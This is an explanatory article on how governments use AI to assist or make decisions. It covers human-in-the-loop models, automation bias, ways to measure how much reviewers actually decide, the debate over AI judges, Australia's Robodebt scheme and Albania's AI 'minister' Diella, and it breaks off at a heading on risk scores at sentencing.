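# AI in government decisions: assisting officials or deciding for them

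## What it means for a machine to assist or to decide

Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare, recommend and sometimes make decisions, such as who receives a benefit or a visa, which defendants await trial in jail, and what a new regulation requires. The software ranges from tools that calculate risk scores, which use past data to estimate how likely a person is to do or suffer something, to language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which produce text in response to requests. Governments that adopt these systems usually promise that an official makes the final decision. This arrangement is commonly called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act, for example by approving the AI output, before it takes effect. Whether that person actually decides anything depends on what the system provides and what the person does with it.

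A claim for a disability benefit might come with a 140-page file containing the claimant's form, hospital letters, an assessor's report and a note from a former employer. An agency could use AI on this file in four ways. The system could sort and label the documents. It could summarise the evidence in two pages. It could recommend an outcome, such as refusal, perhaps with a score. Or it could draft the ruling, with findings of fact and reasons, and leave an officer to sign it. In all four cases, the officer's name appears under the decision.

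Officers make *deliberative use* of an AI output when they weigh it as one input and reach their own conclusion. Use is *determinative* when the output in practice fixes the outcome, whether or not a person signs the decision. Both terms describe what the officer does, so the type of software does not settle which one applies. An officer who has read the file may reject a drafted refusal and grant the claim. But a summary that recommends nothing can determine the outcome if it omits the hospital letter about the claimant's spine and the officer never opens the file. The risk of determinative use grows as the software goes from organising the file to drafting the ruling, because each step leaves the officer less to do and makes disagreeing more work.

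*Meaningful human involvement* is review by someone who has the authority, information, skill and time to reach a different result, and who uses them. Its opposite is *rubber-stamping*, approving an output without examining whether it is right. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out criteria for review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the ICO's criteria, reviewers should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and step in before the decision reaches the person concerned. The definition here adds enough time to do all this. Courts have distinguished legally between meaningful involvement and rubber-stamping in their own ways.

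### Stages of a decision and places in the loop

The four treatments of the benefit claim correspond roughly to a scheme from engineering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Organising the file belongs to gathering, summarising to analysis, and recommending to choice. Drafting a ruling covers the choice and part of the execution, since only the signature and the posting of the letter remain. An agency can automate each function to a different degree, so whether a decision is automated rarely has a single answer. The paper also warns that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to weigh evidence now checks a machine's draft, which calls for different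 skills.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual meanings of three phrases for the person's role. A human *in the loop* takes an active part in the system's operating cycle. A human *on the loop* supervises and intervenes only when necessary. With the human *out of the loop*, the system runs without direct human input. The officer is in the loop if the drafted refusal goes out only once she signs it. She is on the loop if it goes out on Friday unless she objects, so the practical difference is whether the refusal is sent when she does nothing.

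People who design, buy or train a system also shape its results, but most writers do not count them as being in the loop. The ICO excludes them because design work happens long before a decision about any particular person and so cannot alter that person's outcome.

### Actual and apparent involvement

All of these phrases could still describe a person who is present but powerless. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) therefore separates two questions where earlier writers had asked one: whether a human has meaningful influence over particular cases, and whether a human appears to have it. The answers give four combinations. The paper uses the term "manifest humanity" for cases where a human appears to decide and does, and its standard example is an ordinary court judgment. In full automation, no human appears to decide and none does. In faux automation, a service seems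 automatic but relies on hidden human labour.

The remaining combination, a human who appears to decide but does not, matters most for government. The authors call it *skeuomorphic humanity*, after the design term for a feature that has lost its function and survives as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Their example does not involve AI. A clerk at a motor vehicle office tells a driver that the insurance card must be on paper, that there are no exceptions, and that the clerk cannot make one. The driver sees a person and expects that a good argument might work, but it cannot. The authors stress that this is harmful because people spend their effort pleading with someone who cannot help, and the public loses sight of how much of the process it has handed to machines.

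The same official can use a machine's output as advice in one case and let it decide another. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who may weigh the score, profile and answers of the successful candidate, but reject another with a click because the automated score was low. Officials at a benefit agency could likewise weigh the evidence before granting one claim and refuse another on its score alone, or treat long files differently from short ones. An accurate account of such an agency would have to establish whether the official or the machine decided each claim.

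### A formal model of the human's part

Chiodo and colleagues try to define "meaningful influence" precisely using an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an idealised computer that pauses at certain points, sends a query to an outside source called the oracle, and continues with the answer. In their model, the decision procedure, including its software, is the machine and the human is the oracle. A query counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The human may also halt the process at any query, but that power alone does not make the query real.

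Counting the real queries yields three kinds of set-up:

- In *trivial monitoring* there are none. The machine's output depends on its data alone, and the human can only let it through or stop it.
- In an *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end, and the human's answer is the result.
- In an *involved interaction* there are several, with no limit fixed in advance, and the machine works on with each answer.

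The paper illustrates trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers a choice among the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable routes. In involved interaction, it starts from the user's wish to visit a sibling, asks when and with what luggage, and ends by suggesting the train. In the benefit office, an officer who can send or hold back a drafted refusal, but cannot grant the claim, is a trivial monitor. If she can also grant the claim, she performs an endpoint action. The interaction is involved if the system asks her how much weight the employer's note deserves, reworks its analysis and returns with another question.

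Computer scientists say that one problem *reduces* to another if a solver for the second can be used to solve the first. An endpoint action corresponds to a "many-one" reduction, which allows a single question and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction corresponds to a "Turing" reduction, which allows as many questions as the work requires. Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where the stakes are high, because it can solve more problems with the same human and because repeated exchange gives people more chances to bring in their values and notice errors early. A fixed questionnaire does not count as involved interaction, however long it is. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically close to one choice among 1,048,576 options, although no official could work through a menu that long.

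The model has a weakness, as its authors concede. It is easy to show that a person is in the loop but hard to show how much that person will do. A procedure can ask the human what one plus one is, or ask something important and then ignore the answer. A set-up that looks sound on paper can also fail because of how people behave. They interpret a German case about credit scores as one in which a lender's apparent endpoint action had shrunk to trivial monitoring because staff looked only at the score.

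Hence their second tool, a list of ways in which human involvement fails. The right-hand column below applies it to the benefit claim.

| Where the failure lies | Failure modes in Chiodo and colleagues (selection) | What it could look like in the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| AI components | unexpected inputs or outputs; problematic self-adaptation | The system misreads a scanned hospital letter |
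| Process and workflow | too little power, time or support; unrealistic expectations | The officer has six minutes per file |
| Human-machine interface | incomplete or incomprehensible outputs; poor training | The screen shows a score and no reasons |
| The human | automation bias, fatigue, overload, lack of courage | The officer doubts the draft and signs anyway |
| Outside circumstances | unreasonable laws or social expectations | A statutory deadline forces bulk approval |

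Failures tend to combine. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States while an employee sat at the wheel to monitor it. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, and warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is about human reaction time. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Only the employee, not the company, was held criminally liable. Chiodo and colleagues take the case as a warning against using the human in the loop as a scapegoat, but their preferred remedy, in which human and machine exchange work more often, makes it harder to trace an error to either of them. A claimant appealing against a refusal would face the same difficulty.

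### Automation bias

Of the human failures in the table, *automation bias* has drawn the most research. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error, using a definition by Mosier and colleagues that is repeated in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring. A commission error means following a wrong instruction, as when the officer signs a refusal that the hospital letter contradicts. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when neither system nor officer notices that the assessor's report is absent. Tools that only organise or summarise are especially likely to lead to omission errors, since they give the officer no recommendation to question. Automation bias differs from *selective adherence*, which means following a machine's advice mainly when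 it matches what one already believed.

Whether people correct an AI system's mistakes seems to depend a good deal on the effort involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they thought well of AI. An officer who can accept a draft with one click but must write two pages to reject it is in much the same position.

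It is unclear how common automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers who had no stake in what they judged, such as whether an offender would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. This is somewhat reassuring for public administration, but officials with daily quotas have the same reason to hurry as online workers. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires overseers to "remain aware" of this bias. Their awareness is hard to audit, and it is easier to check which errors they catch and miss.

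### Measuring influence

One way to place an office between deliberative and determinative use is to ask how far the recommendation moves the result. For like cases:

*influence = chance of refusal when the AI recommends refusal − chance of refusal when it recommends a grant*

Influence is 1 when the outcome always follows the machine's recommendation and 0 when the recommendation makes no difference. Suppose an agency prepares 200 closely matched test claims and attaches "refuse" to a random half and "grant" to the rest. If officers refuse 85 of the 100 claims marked "refuse" and 15 of the 100 marked "grant", influence is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. If they refuse 52 of the first group and 48 of the second, it is 0.04.

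The words "for like cases" matter because a competent system recommends refusal mostly for weak claims, which officers would have refused anyway. If half of all claims are weak, and officers and the machine each judge 95% of claims correctly, make their mistakes independently, and never see each other's work, officers will refuse 90.5% of the claims that the machine would refuse and 9.5% of those it would grant. That is a difference of 81 percentage points, even though neither influences the other. Without a correction for this, ordinary case records would make independent officials appear to be following the machine.

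A machine's strong influence on an official's choice does not prove that something is wrong. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a measure based on how far a person's choice depends on the machine's classification. It uses *sensitivity*, a standard score for how well a person or machine tells true cases from false ones. The better the human's own sensitivity, the less the human's choice depends on the machine. The model also limits the pair's combined sensitivity to the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. With a machine at 2 and an officer at 1, the limit is √5, or about 2.24, so even a perfect combination improves little on the machine alone. A weak reviewer working with a strong machine does well to defer to it, but the machine is then in substance deciding, and an agency that promises human judgement should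 say so.

### Why agreement is not enough

Agencies report officials' rate of agreement with the system more often than their *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers find and correct. Suppose a benefit office receives 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of the wrong ones and change nothing else. Reviewers therefore agreed with the system on 97% of drafts but had a catch rate of 30%. The other 70 wrong drafts become decisions, so 7% of all decisions are wrong.

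Now vary the office and hold agreement constant:

| Office | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Drafts changed | Agreement | Catch rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, alert reviewers | 30 | 30, all wrong ones | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| The office above | 100 | 30, all wrong ones | 97% | 30% | 7% |
| Poor machine, passive reviewers | 300 | 30, all wrong ones | 97% | 10% | 27% |
| Reviewers who change the wrong files | 100 | 30, all correct ones | 97% | 0% | 13% |

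If reviewers change only wrong drafts, the share they change equals the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. A figure of 3% may come from 3% × 100%, 10% × 30% or 30% × 10%, and the agreement rate is the same in all three cases. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, has a similar ambiguity because it measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. On its own, that rate combines people who follow bad advice with people who recognise good advice, so it needs to be read alongside the accuracy figures that the experiment also collected.

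High agreement between officials and a system can still be a warning sign. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the British regulator wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. To find out why officials agree so often, an agency needs cases where it already knows the right answer, or cases that officials judge without seeing the system's answer.

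The agency can get known answers by *planting errors*, which means adding test claims with deliberately wrong drafts to the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60 of 200, the estimated catch rate is 30%, with a margin of error from about 24% to 37%. The agency can then estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers corrected 30 real drafts, a 30% catch rate implies that about 100 were wrong and about 70 were missed. This holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the 30 corrections were right. The agency must also count how often reviewers "correct" sound drafts, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accordingly treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which overseers must pick out the cues of a problem. It adds that a poor interface or too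 little time can hide those cues, so a low catch rate may be due to working conditions rather than the reviewer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews one such test from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An agreement rate would not have revealed these drops in accuracy. The figures do not carry over to benefit offices, or even to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and its errors were frequent.

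*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, already lists a similar test as an option. Organisations can run "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information to make sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO also expects them to log each override (a human decision that departs from the machine's output) and the reasons for it. Such a test checks the reviewers but cannot replace them. Under the ICO's draft guidance, ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

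An agency can use *randomly withheld outputs* to measure how much the machine's draft influences officers. It hides and stores the draft for, say, one file in ten, chosen at random, and officers decide those claims from the documents alone. Suppose officers reach the machine's result in 97% of the files where they see the draft. If they also reach it in 96% of the hidden files, they mostly agree with the machine independently. If they reach it in only 75% of the hidden files, seeing the draft accounts for 22 points of the agreement. To determine whether that influence helps or harms, a senior panel would have to decide the disputed files afresh, without the draft.

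A cheaper variant is to have people make a judgement before they see the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, had participants identify an object, then showed some of them a contradicting recommendation and counted how often they switched to a wrong answer. The rates in the two samples were 9.0% and 3.9%. An agency could copy this design by having officers enter a provisional view before the draft opens. This would catch only errors of commission, a limitation the paper acknowledges in its own experiment. It would miss an officer who overlooks the missing assessor's report because the system also overlooked it.

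## Should AI ever decide? The argument over AI judges and ministers

Tests that plant errors or withhold drafts show an agency how much its officials actually decide, but not whether officials should be the ones deciding. If a system judged more benefit claims correctly than the officers who check it, the agency could send out the system's decisions directly and spare claimants the wait for a check and the officers' mistakes. Some legal scholars want governments to do this once the technology is good enough. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister went further and presented an AI "minister".

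People who think AI should assist and never decide tend to give several reasons at once. The reasons are easier to assess as separate premises:

- *Legitimacy.* The law confers public power on particular office-holders, and nobody else may exercise it.
- *Accountability.* Somebody must answer for each decision.
- *Reasons.* The state owes the person affected an account of why it decided as it did.
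- *Individual justice.* General rules miss unusual cases, so someone must be able to judge a case on its own merits.
- *Value choices.* Many decisions trade one good against another, and that trade belongs to people whom the public can challenge or remove.

A further belief, that people simply decide better than machines, often does much of the work without anyone stating it.

### What a human decision-maker adds

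An officer may refuse a claim because a statute empowers her to, or empowers someone who has delegated the task to her. A legislature could give the same power to a machine, so a lack of legitimacy in this narrow sense prevents AI decisions only until the law changes. However, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, Stern (2024), an appeal judge in New South Wales, finds a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. It is harder to say whether a machine could hold an office at all, since an office carries duties that its holder has to accept.

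In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024), the philosopher Stern was answering, considers AI tools that would replace appeal judges. As a concession to his opponents, he sets aside mercy, equity and democracy and asks only about the rule of law in a thin sense, chiefly whether officials apply the rules that the state has announced. A consistent machine looks well suited to that, but he argues that the rule of law matters because it respects people's capacity to reason about how to act, and that respect depends partly on how a decision is reached. He borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws* between two doctors who might prescribe the same medicine. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries off, while the free doctor investigates the illness, explains it, and treats the patient only with consent.

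Explanations of machine decisions can fail in several ways. The explanation may be a trade secret, or even the system's makers may not have one. A claimant may be unable to follow it. It may also give the wrong kind of reason. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcome of American patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Such predictions may be accurate, but no court could give the name of a law firm as its reason for a judgment. Finally, a system may produce a proper legal justification that played no part in reaching the result, so a claimant who is refused still doesn't know what caused the refusal.

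Tasioulas thinks that even if engineers solved all of this, AI judging would still lack a human judge who commits herself to a particular ruling and whom litigants can hold to it. Defenders of AI judging reply that the officials who chose the system and the engineers who built it remain responsible. He accepts this, but says they are responsible for something other than the individual ruling. The head of a benefit agency who buys a system answers to all claimants together for how it generally performs, but she never decided that a particular claimant's spine was sound enough for work. He argues that litigants value having a person who decided their case, even when they lose and think the ruling wrong. He leaves open how much accuracy a state should give up for this.

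Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, focuses on individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A system that learns from past cases generalises by design, so Binns concludes that only human judgement can provide individual justice. He also acknowledges that individual judgement is in tension with consistency, and that an agency may distribute it unevenly. For example, a benefit office that sent only "complex" files to an officer might find that most of them came from claimants with a lawyer.

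### Does anyone have a right to a human decision?

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to wholly automated decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that a general right of this kind has no sound basis. He first defines it as a right to human judgement after a machine has classified the particular person. Every system would already satisfy a right to human involvement of any sort, because people choose its goals and training data.

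Huq argues that accuracy does not support such a right, because on tasks that both humans and machines can do, machines often make fewer errors across the whole population. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, then went back to human choices with a far lower hit rate. He argues that the demand for reasons does not support the right either, because officials often give none. For example, police stop people in the street and the US Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation. Huq adds that designers have already put reasons into a system when they choose what it should predict and from which data. That reply is only partly convincing, because those reasons justify a general policy and don't tell a claimant why the agency refused her in particular.

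Huq looks more closely at the complaint that machines judge people by statistics. He imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend walking past sees that it is blue. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been another colour. The difference matters when the state punishes people for what they did, because a penalty they would have received whatever they did gives them no reason to behave. It matters much less for predictions, which make up most government uses of machine learning. Machines can also use individual evidence, and humans can rely on statistics, so Huq finds no general case for a human decision-maker even on this point.

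Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. In a passage quoted by Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a welfare claimant or a defendant may have to watch a powerful stranger air her failings and rank her in a few minutes. An impersonal system might humiliate her less. Huq would therefore replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system trained on sound data and compatible with due process, privacy and equality.

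Huq makes a large exception, however. He holds that machine decisions are unsuitable for questions with an ethical or other normative element, and he acknowledges that many questions before courts have one. He thus rejects the general right but keeps the premise about value choices, which by itself would leave much adjudication to people. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also thinks the European right has failed at everything its supporters wanted, from accuracy to dignity. But he draws a different conclusion from Huq and looks for legal mechanisms other than a person in the loop to protect human agency.

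### The case for AI judges

The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that we should judge a decision-maker by its results rather than by how it reached them. He proposes a contest in which a computer and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing which is the machine's. If the machine does at least as well as the average human, he considers it an adequate substitute. It need not match the best judges, because it would replace average ones.

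For questions of law, the panel's test is whether an opinion persuades them. Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness because experts disagree about which legal answers are correct, and a panellist who is truly persuaded has, by definition, concluded that the result is right. This also tells the machine how to decide. For each possible result *r*, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*, and estimates how persuasive that opinion would be, *P(M(r))*. It then chooses:

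*decision = the result r for which P(M(r)) is greatest*

If the best opinion for granting a benefit would persuade 80% of evaluators and the best opinion for refusing it would persuade 60%, the machine grants the benefit. Volokh recognises that persuasion is a poor guide to facts, so he would test fact-finding on cases where the organisers know the truth, for instance because decisive evidence emerged later. An agency that plants errors in its officers' workload is also testing against answers it already knows.

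Volokh would introduce AI judges in stages. Courts would first use AI to draft opinions for human judges to review. If the judges almost never had to correct the drafts, and the system then passed the blind contest, it would become the judge. That one evaluation would replace thousands of reviews of individual drafts, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's briefs once it makes her a partner. Volokh accepts that replacing US federal judges would require a constitutional amendment, and he considers hacking a serious practical danger. Under his proposal, AI judges would also have to write fuller opinions than many human judges do, because the public would have no other reason to trust them.

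The comparison with a law firm has weaknesses. Judges may rarely correct a system's drafts because they have stopped reading them. A new partner also remains the same person, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind a system overnight, so a contest would certify only one version. And Volokh acknowledges that his AI judge would give reasons *supporting* its result, which need not be the reasons it reached that result. Tasioulas calls such after-the-fact justification "fool's gold".

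Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that where AI outperforms people, the public should have a right to demand it and institutions should have a duty to deploy it. In some circumstances, she argues, the law should forbid human intervention. She objects that lawmakers list AI's failings without asking whether people do any better. She wants them to compare the two on current performance, access and scale, opacity, how easily errors can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. Aviation already has some rules that require automation. For example, aircraft must have the autopilot on to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

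The size of court backlogs is a strong point in Lobel's favour. Tasioulas himself reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. For someone at the back of the queue, a human decision may come too late to help. Lobel's aviation example works less well for a benefit office, because no instrument shows whether an officer gave the right weight to an employer's note, the way an altimeter shows whether the autopilot held its height.

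### How inconsistent are people, and would AI be better?

Much of the case for AI judges rests on how widely human decisions vary. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation *noise*. A judge may decide differently after his football team loses. Some judges are harsher than others overall, and some are harsh only towards particular groups. In a US study they cite of asylum applications assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Sunstein claims that an algorithm has no noise, because it gives the same answer in identical cases.

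Recent tests of language models have had mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences proposed by several models with sentences from human judges. Every model deviated less from the judges' average than the judges themselves did. The paper treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the average may not be the right sentence. Suppose three judges propose 2, 4 and 6 years, and a model proposes 5. The average is 4, so the model is 1 year away from it and the judges are 1.33 years away on average. If the right sentence is 2 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of only 2. Closeness to the average shows only that a model's sentences are typical, though that could still help a defendant who might otherwise have been assigned the harshest judge.

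*Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how language models interpret legal texts and found that changing the format of a question could completely change the answer. The models' judgements also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Sunstein's claim holds for a fixed formula with fixed inputs, but a language model's answer may depend on how a clerk words the request, and no claimant could see this noise. Standard wording would remove much of the variation, although it would also lock in whichever answer that wording happened to produce.

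Human failings do not show that a machine would do better at everything that matters. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, which arguments for AI based on human error leave out. An experiment with federal judges gives some idea of how those considerations affect decisions in practice.

### The same appeal before judges and a language model

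In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for earlier studies. In one of those studies, 31 US federal judges had decided it. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Comparing rulings across the versions shows which of the two factors influenced the decision-maker.

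Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had decided the same appeal resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by explicitly telling it to take sympathy into account. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their published summary, the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

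On one reading, GPT-4o was the better judge because it applied the law, while experienced judges let a defendant's likeability affect the outcome of a war crimes appeal. A litigant with an unattractive history would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o. On the other reading, the judges knew when applying precedent strictly would produce an injustice, and GPT-4o was as rigid as a student. The summary favours the second reading and concludes that judging may need something AI "by its nature" cannot supply. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted that summary, and Posner and Saran edited it lightly. In the paper itself, they leave the question more open and say the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what law is.

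The experiment cannot show which reading is right. Its 31 judges all decided the same case, and about eight saw each of the four versions. Responding to sympathetic facts is also not necessarily wise. Tasioulas points out that equity, departing from a rule to avoid injustice, responds to real reasons for an exception, so someone would have to show that the sympathetic facts supplied such a reason. The resemblance to students proves little, since students might be right to follow precedent and unfit to be judges for other reasons. The prompts failed on one model from 2024, and later models may be easier to steer.

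In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges, because models' explanations of their results are unreliable, courts belong to a web of institutions that would be hard to reproduce, and models are trained on published opinions, which record how judges justify decisions rather than how they make them. For a case so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Greater accuracy would not meet this objection, because neither result in such a case is more accurate than the other.

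### Which premises depend on performance

Better AI would weaken some of the case for human decision-makers and leave the rest untouched.

| Premise | What better performance could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Whether a legislature has good grounds to change the law | Who may exercise the power until it does |
| Accountability | How many errors there are to answer for | Who answers for those that remain |
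| Reasons | Whether the letter is clear and legally sound | Whether the stated reasons produced the result |
| Individual justice | Whether the system notices the unusual fact | Whether anyone may depart from the rule because of it |
| Value choices | What each option would probably lead to | Which of those effects matters more |

Research that reveals how models reach their outputs could one day close the gap described under "reasons", but more accurate decisions would not. The unstated belief that people decide better is the argument most vulnerable to improvements in AI, because it is only a claim about performance.

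That belief can be hard for an agency to test even on predictions, which seem the easiest case, because the agency often never learns the right answer. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus run contests on questions whose answers eventually become known, so the organisers can score people and AI systems on the same questions. But a government that turns away a visa applicant never learns whether she would have overstayed, so it may be unable to show whether its officers predict better or worse than an AI system would.

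The evidence on legal questions is mixed. The models in Posner's choice-of-law experiment made no mistakes where judges did, but those in *Not ready for the bench* could change their answers when the format of the question changed. Turning a 140-page benefit file into a ruling is a more open-ended task than either. A model might settle on its first reading of the file, miss the finding that matters, or rate its own draft above a better one by an officer. An agency would need to test for that last weakness before letting a model review its own rulings. But such weaknesses may not last, so it would be unwise to rest the case for human officials on them.

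### Robodebt: automation without AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong when even a very simple automated process determines decisions. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system did not use AI. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefit.

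A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. Before Robodebt, officers treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under the scheme, the recipient had to show that the averaged figure was wrong, often with payslips several years old. If she couldn't, the department could demand repayment based on the average.

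In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The scheme had no noise in Sunstein's sense, since it made the same mistake about everyone with uneven earnings. An officer looking at their payslips would have seen the problem at once. A better system might have detected it too, but the scheme would still have been unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the law did not permit debts calculated this way.

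People were responsible for the scheme in the broad sense, since they designed it, approved it and defended it for years. The Commission could eventually question ministers and senior officials by name. But a recipient who telephoned in 2017 had nobody to question, because no official had decided that she owed the money. Her position illustrates Tasioulas's distinction between answering for a system and answering for a decision.

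### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government openly claimed to have given a machine authority. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system with the avatar of a woman in traditional dress, would join his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* (2025), he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, making them entirely free of corruption. The government gave no details of human oversight. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents.

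The appointment was less novel in law than the announcement suggested, because President Bajram Begaj's decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The authority therefore stayed with a human office-holder. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition nevertheless called the appointment unconstitutional, and that Diella would not have sole charge of procurement.

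Later statements suggest that it has much less than that. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's own Media and Information Agency, quotes the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as aiming to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In November 2026 Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, as 24 Orë reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. At the launch, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would "soon" work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he also said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, and contrasted this with early statements about the idea. Together, these statements suggest that officials intend to use the system in awarding contracts,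 but that it does not yet award them itself. Diella still has the title of minister, and its visible work is helping people on a website and delivering messages.

Diella is therefore closer to faux automation, in which a machine appears to decide and people do the work, than to a real AI decision-maker. This is risky in procurement, because a losing bidder who hears that an incorruptible machine ran the tender may not think to ask who wrote the specification or chose the data. By Diella's first anniversary, the Albanian state agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

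## Risk scores given to judges, police and caseworkers

Courts, police forces and welfare agencies were giving risk scores to their staff long before any government appointed an AI minister, and the scores were nearly always meant as advice. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions now use one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when judges decide on bail. Software uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

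A second step, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail. Every jurisdiction computes the scores the same way but writes its own framework, so the same defendant might get a recommendation of release in one county and of bail in the next. Local officials therefore decide how much risk is too much before the judge sees the case. The judge receives the scores and the recommendation alongside the police account of the arrest, and may accept, modify or ignore them.

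### Loomis: a score at sentencing

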